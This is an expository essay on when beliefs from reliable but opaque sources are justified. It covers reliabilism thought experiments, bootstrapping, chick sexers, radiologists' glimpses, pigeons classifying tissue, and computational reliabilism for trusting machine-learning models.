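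Jack Lyons looks instead at where the faculty came from. He holds that a non-inferential belief is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system develops through a combination of learning and inborn constraints, and its outputs don't result from reasoning that the person can introspect. Vision is the standard example. The tempucomp is neither learned nor inborn, so Truetemp's beliefs clearly fail the condition. BonJour never said how Norman became clairvoyant, but Lyons thinks readers assume something like an accident with radioactive waste.

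To support this, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether it is reliable, yet his belief about where his president is seems justified. Beddor replies with a cousin, Noramoon, who was born without the power but gained an even better version of it from radioactive waste an hour after birth. On Lyons's view, Nyrmoon is justified and Noramoon isn't, which is hard to accept given how alike they are otherwise. There is also a simpler explanation of why Nyrmoon seems better off than Norman. As Beddor notes, following Ghijsen, readers naturally assume that Nyrmoon has used his clairvoyance before and has seen others of his species use it successfully. If the story rules that out, it is much less obvious that he is justified.

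Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into two grades, animal and reflective. Kvanvig explains in *Sosa's virtue epistemology* that both are built on "apt" belief, which is belief that is true because the believer is competent. Animal knowledge is apt belief. Reflective knowledge also requires believers to have a competent view of their own competence, so that they can see why they are likely to be right. Norman may therefore have animal knowledge of where the president is, but not reflective knowledge. The same is true of Truetemp if the device counts as part of his competence. If it counts only as the surgeon's work, he doesn't even have animal knowledge, which is close to Burge's conclusion about entitlement and secretly connected machines.

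Sosa's division explains why people disagree about these cases, since each side may have a different grade of knowledge in mind, but it doesn't explain why Norman seems irrational. A plover also lacks reflective knowledge of where the fox is, and nobody thinks the plover irrational. Kornblith also doubts that the reflective grade is better, because reflection is meant to make us more reliable and, he argues, often doesn't.

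Goldman's diagnosis, with Ghijsen's amendment or something like it, seems the best of these replies to the Norman case. It explains the difference between the adult and the baby, and it doesn't depend on whether the power came from evolution or from an accident. Greco's requirement that beliefs respond to counterevidence also helps with the Truetemp case, because the device both gives Truetemp beliefs and interferes with how he handles evidence.

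### How stable the verdicts are

These arguments use verdicts about imaginary people as evidence. A 2008 experiment by Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg suggested that people's verdicts on Truetemp depend on what they have just read. The researchers gave 228 undergraduates four short cases in varying orders. In their version of Truetemp, a falling rock "rewires" the brain of a man called Charles so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. The second case was a clear example of knowledge: a chemist has read in a leading journal that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas when mixed. The third was a clear example of ignorance: a man has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. The fourth was the fake barn case.

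On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 for those who read about Charles first, 2.4 for those who had just read about the chemist, and 3.2 for those who had just read about the coin. Swain and her colleagues concluded that philosophers shouldn't use the case as evidence against reliabilism. They pointed out that Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge in his book just before he introduces Truetemp, which might have made readers less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature.

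Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. The closest repetition had 1,626 participants, each of whom read about Charles either alone or after one other case:

| Question and version of the case | Charles alone | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, average from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Same version, 1,626 people, average from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
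| Same version, 740 people, share answering "yes, he knows" | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Lehrer's wording, 555 people, share answering "yes, he knows" | 61% | 65% | 68% |

Only the experiment with 740 people found a large shift. It appeared after the case of ignorance and after the fake barn case, which raised the share answering "yes" to 52 per cent. When the wording was very close to Lehrer's own, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. This fits Knobe's review of two decades of such research, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, which finds that people's philosophical intuitions shift much less than early studies suggested.

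So the order effect is a weak reason to ignore Truetemp. A better reason for caution is that many people in the same experiments didn't share Lehrer's verdict that Charles lacks knowledge. When they read nearly Lehrer's own words with no other case beforehand, about six in ten said that Charles does know the temperature. This doesn't prove that he does. Nagel mentions a general tendency to credit people with knowledge too readily, especially when we know that their beliefs are true. But we shouldn't reject a theory of knowledge just because Charles seems not to know, when most readers say he does. The experiments asked about knowledge, so they do little to support or undermine BonJour's claim about justification.

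### Bootstrapping

A different objection concerns what a person could go on to learn from a source that they trust without reasons. Jonathan Vogel introduced it in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. Each morning she goes through the same steps:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
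2. She believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two together: the gauge reads "full", and the tank is full.
4. She deduces that the gauge is right this time.

The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes that it is right again. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and infers that the gauge is reliable.

Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism implies that she is justified in the first two steps. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction from justified beliefs. She should therefore be justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything. This method would also have given a gauge with a stuck needle ten out of ten.

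Roxanne is wrong to conclude from the readings alone that the gauge works. Suppose that the gauge is equally likely to be perfect or broken, that a broken gauge points at random to one of four levels, and that the tank is equally likely to be at any of those levels each morning. Then any particular sequence of ten readings has the same probability, (1/4)¹⁰, whether the gauge is perfect or broken, so the readings should leave her 50 per cent confident that it works. If she had also checked the tank with a dipstick each morning and found that it agreed with the gauge every time, she could be almost certain that the gauge worked, because a broken one would match the dipstick ten times in a row with a probability of about one in a million.

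Stewart Cohen showed that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. If I may believe that a card is red just because it looks red, I can go through a stack of cards and conclude that my colour vision has been right every time. The obvious way to prevent this is to accept that a source gives people knowledge only if they know it is reliable, a principle that Cohen discusses and *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* restates. But people would then need a second source to learn that the first was reliable, and they would need to know that the second was reliable too. This threatens to lead to general scepticism.

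Less drastic remedies allow beliefs like Roxanne's about the tank and block only the conclusion about the gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, treats her procedure as a "no-lose" investigation, one that could never have counted against the hypothesis. Cohen's own solution used the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge, while Markie, in *Easy Knowledge*, offers solutions that don't need it. Banning no-lose investigations seems the most natural remedy, because it explains what is wrong with Roxanne's method without requiring everyone to prove that their eyesight is reliable.

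### Three users of a model

Suppose a network that reads scans is reliable, and three doctors believe its correct verdict that a patient has a tumour. Dr Clark knows nothing about the network. Dr Baker has read that it was right on 940 of 1,000 checked cases. Dr Davis has tested it only by resubmitting the same scans and checking whether it repeats its verdicts.

Clark's case is the closest to Norman's. BonJour would say that Clark isn't justified, since from Clark's own point of view the network's verdict might as well be a guess. Reliabilism without defeaters implies that he is justified if the relevant process is "believing this network", but not if it is "believing whatever a screen displays". Nagel's point about Truetemp's unreflective acceptance gives some reason to prefer the second description.

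On Goldman's account, the answer depends on what else Clark knows. Norman's trouble was that clairvoyance is so unlikely that he should have expected to see some evidence of it. A program that reads scans well is not so unlikely, and if Clark found the network on a hospital's system, he has some reason to think somebody checked it. He then resembles Nyrmoon, who has seen others rely on the same faculty. If he found it on an unknown website, he has good reason to expect that many such programs are bad, so his belief is defeated even though this one happens to be excellent.

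Under Greco's condition, Clark's reliance on the network could become part of his cognitive character over time if he would stop trusting it after a biopsy contradicted it, but not if nothing would change his mind. Lyons's restriction is stricter. Clark's ability to read the word "tumour" comes from learning and inborn capacities, but his step from reading the word to believing there is a tumour doesn't obviously come from any primal system of his. The network learned from examples, but Clark didn't do that learning. So Lyons's view seems to imply that Clark isn't justified unless he has an inference to rely on.

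For Sosa, Clark has no reflective knowledge. Whether he has animal knowledge depends on whether his belief is true because of his own competence, and most of the credit seems to belong to the network and its builders. A doctor who was good at choosing which programs to trust would have a better claim to animal knowledge. These theories were all made for human minds, which is one reason Durán proposes computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for algorithms.

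The theories come much closer to agreeing about Baker, because Baker makes an inference. BonJour can accept the belief if Baker has good reason to trust the report of the test. Goldman requires a justified premise and a good inference from it, and Lyons's restriction doesn't apply to inferential beliefs. Greco has no reason to object if Baker handles evidence about the network as carefully as other evidence. Baker also has at least the beginnings of Sosa's reflective knowledge, because Baker has a view about why the verdict is likely to be true. But all this depends on knowing the test's result. Someone who has heard only that the network "was tested" doesn't know how often it was right, and is only slightly better off than Clark.

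Davis believes the network's verdict on each scan, notes that the network gave the same verdict again, and counts this as a correct answer. After fifty scans, Davis concludes that the network is reliable. BonJour would reject this conclusion. Unrestricted reliabilism allows it for the same reason that it allows Roxanne's, and adding Goldman's defeaters doesn't help, since Davis may have no evidence against the network. On Lyons's view, the reasoning fails at the start because the verdicts that Davis counts as facts aren't yet justified. Greco could reject it at the same point if Davis would ignore outside evidence of mistakes. Sosa's position is less clear, because he allows people to use their faculties to learn that those faculties are reliable. He could still say that Davis has used only one source, and that a competent judgment of its reliability would need others.

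Asking a model again can sometimes produce evidence against it, so unlike Roxanne's method, it isn't always a no-lose investigation. A simple classifier with fixed weights will normally return the same output for the same scan, so repeating the question reveals nothing about its accuracy. But language models often vary their answers between runs, and if one answers "tumour" three times and "no tumour" twice, Davis has a reason to doubt it. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it only counts against errors that vary between runs. The network that partly relied on the space above patients' shoulders would have made the same mistake on the same x-ray every time. To detect such a mistake, Davis would need a biopsy, another test or a colleague who can read scans, just as trainee chick sexers need someone to tell them which chicks they got wrong.

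## Studies of people and animals who judge well and cannot say how

Egg producers want only female chicks, but a chick's sex isn't obvious until about a month after it hatches. In the late 1920s, specialists in Japan found a way to tell on the first day. A chick sexer gently squeezes the bird to open its vent and looks at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. Philosophers like the example because sexers often say they don't know how they decide. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

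In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers who had worked full time for an average of 24 years. The sexers put their best accuracy at about 99.4 per cent, at some 960 birds an hour. These are their own figures, but they had good reason to know them, because hatcheries paid by results. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid one cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who got fewer than 97.2 per cent right would have lost money.

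None of the five chick sexers remembered learning from diagrams. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked their work. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. A sexer could still hide possible mistakes by calling every doubtful chick male.

### What a minute of instruction did

Biederman and Shiffrar wanted to see how much of the skill they could put into words. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures. They noticed that the male's bead bulges outwards while the female's is flat or hollow, and Carlson agreed. They then gave the pictures to students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. These novices got 60.5 per cent right at first. After spending about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for, they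 got 84 per cent. People who tried again without reading the page did slightly worse than before.

The five professionals got only 72 per cent of the same pictures right, but Biederman and Shiffrar thought it very unlikely that their novices, after a minute's reading, could match professionals in a hatchery. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types. If we weight them by how common each type is, the professionals' score rises to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90. Sexers can also vary the pressure on a live chick to see the bead's shape, which they can't do with a photograph.

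More tellingly, the instructed novices tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. After instruction, the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both were now using the same cue. So a good part of this supposedly inexplicable skill is easy to explain, and some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". The rest may be harder to put into words, because the bead's shape is unclear in rare types and sexers seem to learn those types one at a time.

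The professionals' low score on photographs shows how narrow a skill can be. Machine-learning researchers would call the change from live birds to unusual pictures a distribution shift, which means that the cases someone faces in practice differ from those they learned from or were tested on.

Horsey argues that chick sexing is psychologically ordinary, since most people can't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. Recognition can also depend on separate features even when it feels like seeing the whole thing at once. Readers feel that they take in words at a glance, but when experimenters asked whether words named a flower, people often accepted "rows", apparently because they had turned the letters into sounds and heard "rose". On Horsey's view, chick sexing is hard to learn only because nothing naturally draws attention to the bead. Once a teacher draws attention to it, students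 can learn the remaining skill unconsciously.

If that is right, the chick sexer is a less exotic example than Norman or Truetemp, and more useful because someone has counted chick sexers' mistakes. Horsey also describes bird-watchers who identify distant birds by their general look, or "jizz". A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised, but when it came closer it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

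### Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second

Some radiologists say they know that a mammogram is bad as soon as it appears. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this on 49 breast specialists in four experiments. The specialists saw each image for half a second, followed in most of the experiments by a blank outline of the breast. They marked where an abnormality was most likely to be and rated how likely the image was to show one. The researchers used only subtle abnormalities.

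They measured performance by d′, which shows how well someone separates two kinds of case:

d′ = z(share of abnormal cases called abnormal) − z(share of normal cases called abnormal)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the radiologists scored about 1. A person who makes both kinds of mistake equally often has a d′ of 1 if they are right about 69 per cent of the time. One of the researchers told WBUR (2016) that the radiologists got about 75 per cent right, and that nobody should ever screen for cancer this way.

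About 3 in 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. Suppose a radiologist relied on a glimpse and correctly classified 69 per cent of the women with cancer and 69 per cent of those without it. The radiologist would flag about 2 of the 3 women with cancer and roughly 300 of the 997 without it.

The radiologists could not say where the problem was. In the first experiment, their marks fell in the right region at best 21 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for random marks, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident. They still did better than chance at identifying abnormal cases when they saw only the opposite breast, which contained no lesion. Evans and colleagues concluded that radiologists respond to something in the overall texture of the tissue. Untrained people do no better than chance at the task, so radiologists learn this skill.

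Other researchers dispute the finding about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that radiologists could detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. The difficulty of the images may explain the difference. *Finding cancer in mammograms* points out that Evans used types of abnormality that experts often miss even with unlimited time.

Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, found a more serious limit when they had 39 readers rate the same 160 images twice, several weeks apart. Given one image with cancer and one without, the average reader would have rated the cancer as more suspicious about 73 per cent of the time in the first round and 72 per cent in the second. But the readers often gave the same image quite different ratings. On a scale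 where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.6, the median reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.52, and agreement between readers was only 0.31. When all the readers' ratings of each image were averaged, the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96, which shows that the images contain a real signal but that a single glimpse picks it up unreliably.

The signal is also more informative when suspicion is high than when it is low, a difference the overall score does not show. A quarter of the images showed cancer, a quarter were normal, and the rest came from women who developed cancer later. Of the 20 images a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 showed cancer and 2 were normal. Of the 20 rated least suspicious, an average of 5 showed cancer and 4 were normal. A strong feeling that something is wrong is therefore worth taking seriously,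 but its absence gives a radiologist almost no information.

### Pigeons that sort images of breast tissue

Radiologists might have reasons, learned from textbooks, that they have forgotten or can't put into words, but pigeons don't have that background. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, showed pigeons images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds pecked one of two coloured buttons to classify the tissue as benign or malignant. They got food if they were right and had to try the same image again if they were wrong. Their accuracy rose from 50 per cent to about 85 per cent in 15 days.

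The birds might simply have memorised the images, so the researchers mixed in new ones. They gave food for either answer to a new image, so that the test wouldn't teach the birds anything. They also trained pigeons on two tasks with mammograms, which were to detect tiny calcium deposits and to tell malignant masses from benign ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Trained images, first test day | New images, first test day | Trained images, next four days | New images, next four days |
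|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue under the microscope | 87 | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| Calcium deposits | 83 | 69 | 84 | 72 |
| Masses | 71 | 50 | 74 | 44 |

The birds had learned something general about tissue and something less reliable about calcium deposits, but they seem only to have memorised the images of masses. Two of the four birds scored about 80 per cent on the masses they had trained on, roughly the same as a panel of radiologists, but even these two did no better than chance on new ones. Someone who saw only the training scores might have thought these two were as good as the radiologists.

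The researchers trained other pigeons on tissue images without differences in colour and brightness. These birds learned the training images as well as the first group had, but got only about 70 per cent of new ones right. So colour and brightness had helped the first group but weren't essential.

Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, found a clearer case of dependence on one cue. They taught four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of normal and abnormal hearts in which a neural network had coloured the main pumping chamber red. The birds could sort new videos that had the red overlay. Without it, they classified most hearts as normal, even in videos they had trained on. The researchers then faded the overlay out, but none of the birds reached the required accuracy once it was gone. People who had learned with the overlay did worse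 without it but still beat chance.

### How learning from feedback resembles gradient descent

Nobody told the pigeons what cancer looks like. They saw an image, gave an answer and found out whether it was right, and their responses changed as a result. Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, argue that a simple associative mechanism may be enough to explain how pigeons master even complicated categories. The models behind this idea have a shared history with neural networks. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* traces both to work on animal conditioning and to the "delta rule":

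change in weight = learning rate × (right answer − output) × input

For the one-weight network described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, the delta rule raises the weight by 0.1 × (3 − 1) × 2 = 0.4, the same step gradient descent took. The two are the same procedure for a simple network with squared error, and this procedure extends to the many layers of larger networks.

The rule also explains why memorising can interfere with learning. If a bird already gets every training image right by remembering it, there is no error to make it learn the features that malignant masses share. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes experiments built on this idea, in which pigeons first had to memorise individual objects and later faced a task they could solve by category. A neural network with enough weights can also memorise its training images instead of learning their shared features. The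 pigeons that relied on the red overlay resemble the network that diagnosed Covid-19 partly from the space above patients' shoulders.

People can learn this way too. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023), Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans gave 15 untrained people nine sessions of mammograms and told them only which category each image belonged to. Twelve of them got better at judging mammograms seen for half a second.

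### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

These examples leave open which experts' intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for research on firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions go right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they had tried to find where they disagreed and had mostly failed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs two things:

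1. An environment regular enough that cues people can notice go with particular outcomes.
2. Enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers later helped them identify the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Chess also meets both conditions, because players get regular positions and clear results. People who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, because outcomes depend so little on anything they can observe.

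Feedback can vary within a single profession. Kahneman pointed out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists seldom learn about the tumours they missed. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

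Skill can develop under the conditions, but only a test can show whether it has. The pigeons got immediate, accurate feedback about the masses, and the images contained enough information for radiologists to get about 80 per cent right. Yet tests showed that the birds had learned nothing that carried over to new images, perhaps because each had trained on only 20 masses.

### Meehl's comparison of experts with formulas

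Paul Meehl made such tests central to clinical psychology. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether students would do well or prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in almost every study. In one, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, but a formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test beat most of the counsellors. Lewis Goldberg's rule for diagnosing psychiatric patients belongs to the same line of research.

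William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, later combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average, a smaller advantage than the early reports might suggest. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were roughly equal in the rest.

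Kahneman and Klein explain that formulas do best where cues are weak, because a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time and a person doesn't. Meehl also saw that experts sometimes have an advantage. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

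Given Meehl's evidence, a clinician's ability to discuss a case and give reasons is no longer a reason to prefer their judgment to a formula's. Most of the counsellors were less accurate than the formula, though they had plenty of reasons for their predictions. But the formulas did better on particular kinds of prediction, so the evidence doesn't support trusting formulas, or networks, in general.

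### Confident explanations that are wrong

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found reason to doubt that the explanations people give for their choices describe how they made them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the experimenters suggested it might have.

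In another experiment, people memorised word pairs that included "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Learning that pair made them about twice as likely to say "Tide". They explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by working out a plausible cause, much as an observer would, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds.

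Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report much more accurately when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they are asked afterwards to explain what they did. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), questioned the stocking experiment, suggesting that shoppers may have looked from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the others. If so, position affected the choice only indirectly, and the shoppers were right to say they didn't choose by position.

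In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Most people didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. These explanations can't have described what led to the original choice.

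A judgment can be good even if the explanation given for it is false. A chick sexer could be right about 99 birds in 100 and wrong about which features reveal their sex. But because explanations can be false, a fluent one is weak evidence that the judgment is sound, whether it comes from an expert or a language model.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that people's confidence in their intuitions is an unreliable guide to whether the intuitions are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped select officers by watching groups of candidates try to get a log over a wall without letting it touch the wall. He and his colleagues felt sure they could see who would lead well. Reports from the officer school showed that their predictions were barely better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group.

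A hospital deciding whether to rely on a radiologist's hunches should therefore check them against biopsies or later scans, including those of patients the radiologist thought were healthy. If the hunches do well on new cases of the kind the hospital sees, it can reasonably use them even if nobody can explain them. The same reasoning supports Dr Baker's trust in a network that was right on 940 of 1,000 checked scans, if the network hadn't trained on those scans and Baker's patients resemble the people in them.

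## Philosophical accounts of when an opaque model may be believed

Radiologists can't say what they saw in half a second, and nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why its output is likely to be right. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined this condition in general terms in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains the definition with Humphreys's comparison to mathematics. A mathematician can go through a proof, decide which steps matter and check them, but nobody can do this for every operation in a large computation.

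Humphreys attributed the opacity of computer calculations to their speed. A person could in principle examine a computation that ran slowly enough, but scientists use computers because they are fast, so in 2004 he concluded that scientists should stop insisting on transparency. Slowing down a neural network would help less, because its weights would still contain no explicit grounds for its output.

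The definition counts a process as opaque to anyone who is ignorant of even one relevant element, so the grammar in a listener's own head is opaque to the listener. Listeners still know what they have heard, so opacity alone can't prevent knowledge.

Many philosophers and computer scientists still responded to opacity by asking for transparency. One tool for this is LIME, which imitates a classifier's behaviour around a single case with a simpler model that people can read. If a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Durán objects that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it. That is true if the user learns only which functions ran. But a doctor who compares LIME's list with medical knowledge of flu is not arguing in a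 circle, because that knowledge comes from outside the classifier.

### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative is computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. On the current definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. Durán understands this as a propensity, meaning how the system would perform over an appropriate range of cases and not just how it has performed so far. To achieve it, people must design, code, use and maintain the system in line with "reliability indicators" of three types:

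1. Technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates, careful handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases.
2. Scientific practice, which covers how well the system builds in accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
3. Social assessment, in which the relevant community debates the outputs, tries to replicate them and compares them with what else it knows.

No single indicator is enough, and the importance of each varies from case to case. Durán compares them with the grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community able to judge what observers report.

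His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for useful drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might help patients, and it identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. On the technical side, the system uses a search method that has long been good at finding paths through linked data. On the scientific side, its links represent accepted relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, and they showed that baricitinib acts on both a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells and proteins that carry inflammatory signals. The social assessment began when other researchers warned that blocking those signals could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests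 supported the drug.

The example shows how all the indicators can work together, but it doesn't show when people may believe an output that nobody has checked. Once the laboratory tests supported baricitinib, researchers had evidence for it that didn't depend on BenevolentAI. Before then, they could treat the output as a good suggestion without believing it.

Durán's example of failure is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network would have ranked the pair correctly about 95 per cent of the time. (Durán treats this figure as the share of faces classified correctly, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels,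 its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it used no theory of crime and its categories had no connection with what social scientists know.

The verdict is right, but the reason given for it is doubtful. Levenson's pigeons classified new images of breast tissue well without a theory of cancer. If reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs, a network with this propensity would be reliable with or without a theory. Better objections are that a score on one collection of photographs doesn't show how well the network would do with other people, and that having a conviction isn't the same as being a criminal. Theory and debate matter because they help people find such problems. On this reading, the indicators are evidence of reliability and don't create it, though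 Durán declines to settle the question.

The choice affects what a user needs in order to be justified. Taken literally, Durán's definition implies that Dr Clark, who knows nothing about the network, is justified if the system is in fact reliable. But Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek's original version also required people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. Clark has no such reasons, whereas Dr Baker can cite the figure of 940 correct verdicts out of 1,000, which is one of the technical indicators.

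### The user's part in the process

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a computer can't by itself be a reliable process for forming beliefs, because a person has to read the output and draw a conclusion. They describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while one of the robot's developers, who knows what the recognition software gets wrong, will be more cautious. The developer's beliefs are more reliable, even though the robot is equally accurate for both.

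Even correct outputs can mislead people. Durán discusses a network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. This was statistically accurate, but hospitals may treat such patients differently. Doctors who assumed that the network was comparing patients under the same care could wrongly conclude that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. So Vandenburgh's point, that a user who accepts every output will be right as often as the model, holds only for users who understand what the outputs mean.

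Most users can't investigate all this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect. Certifiers would also examine how trained users perform with the system. Baker would then have better support for the figure of 940 than an unknown person's report, but would still be relying on somebody's word.

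The original version of computational reliabilism listed four sources of reliability: formal checks and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise the more basic objection that the last two help only if the field already has good standards for using models. But introducing models often disrupts a field's standards. Judges, for example, have no agreed view of how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate that someone will reoffend. The theory may therefore presuppose the well-ordered practice it is supposed to help establish.

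This objection has much less force when something other than expert opinion can show that the model is wrong. With a scan classifier, for example, a biopsy can show that the network and all the doctors are wrong. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgments in South Korea and Denmark. With only expert opinion for comparison, that mismatch doesn't establish who was right. Certifiers also can't certify a system as accurate until someone has settled what counts as a correct answer.

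### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys himself came to doubt that counting correct outputs was enough to establish reliability. If a face-recognition program is nearly always right but once places an innocent person at a murder scene, the error hardly changes its accuracy. Humphreys thought an error this serious could still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán takes the objection seriously and answers it differently for different kinds of error:

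- A grave error may be a random fault. In that case, run the program again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic, and otherwise people may put it down to bad luck.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
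- People may have trusted the program for a bad reason, such as Wu and Zhang's accuracy score. They should replace that reason when a better one becomes available.
- Nobody may have thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Here Durán relies on experts to examine the output and, if necessary, overrule earlier judgments of the program's reliability.

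This is sensible advice for people who have discovered an error, but most of it doesn't help them decide whether to believe the next output. Rerunning the program is also a poor test for classifiers like the one Dr Davis tested, because they repeat their mistakes and almost all their errors would count as systematic.

The objection also combines two concerns, how often a source is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have tumours. One network finds all 100 but also reports tumours in ten healthy patients. A second misses ten tumours and makes no other mistakes. Each is wrong about ten patients, but the missed tumours are probably worse. Yet the second network's "no tumour" verdicts are right 900 times out of 910, or about 99 per cent of the time, while the first network's "tumour" verdicts are right 100 times out of 110, or about 91 per cent. A doctor has more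 reason to believe the second network's "no tumour" verdict and may also have more reason to order another test before acting on it.

On Schmidt and Blatt's view, the harm affects whether the belief itself is justified, because justification requires more reliability when the moral stakes are higher. They use a familiar example in which someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. We may say that this person knows it will open tomorrow if little depends on it, but not if a late deposit would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute this view, but the doctor should order the test whether or not it is right.

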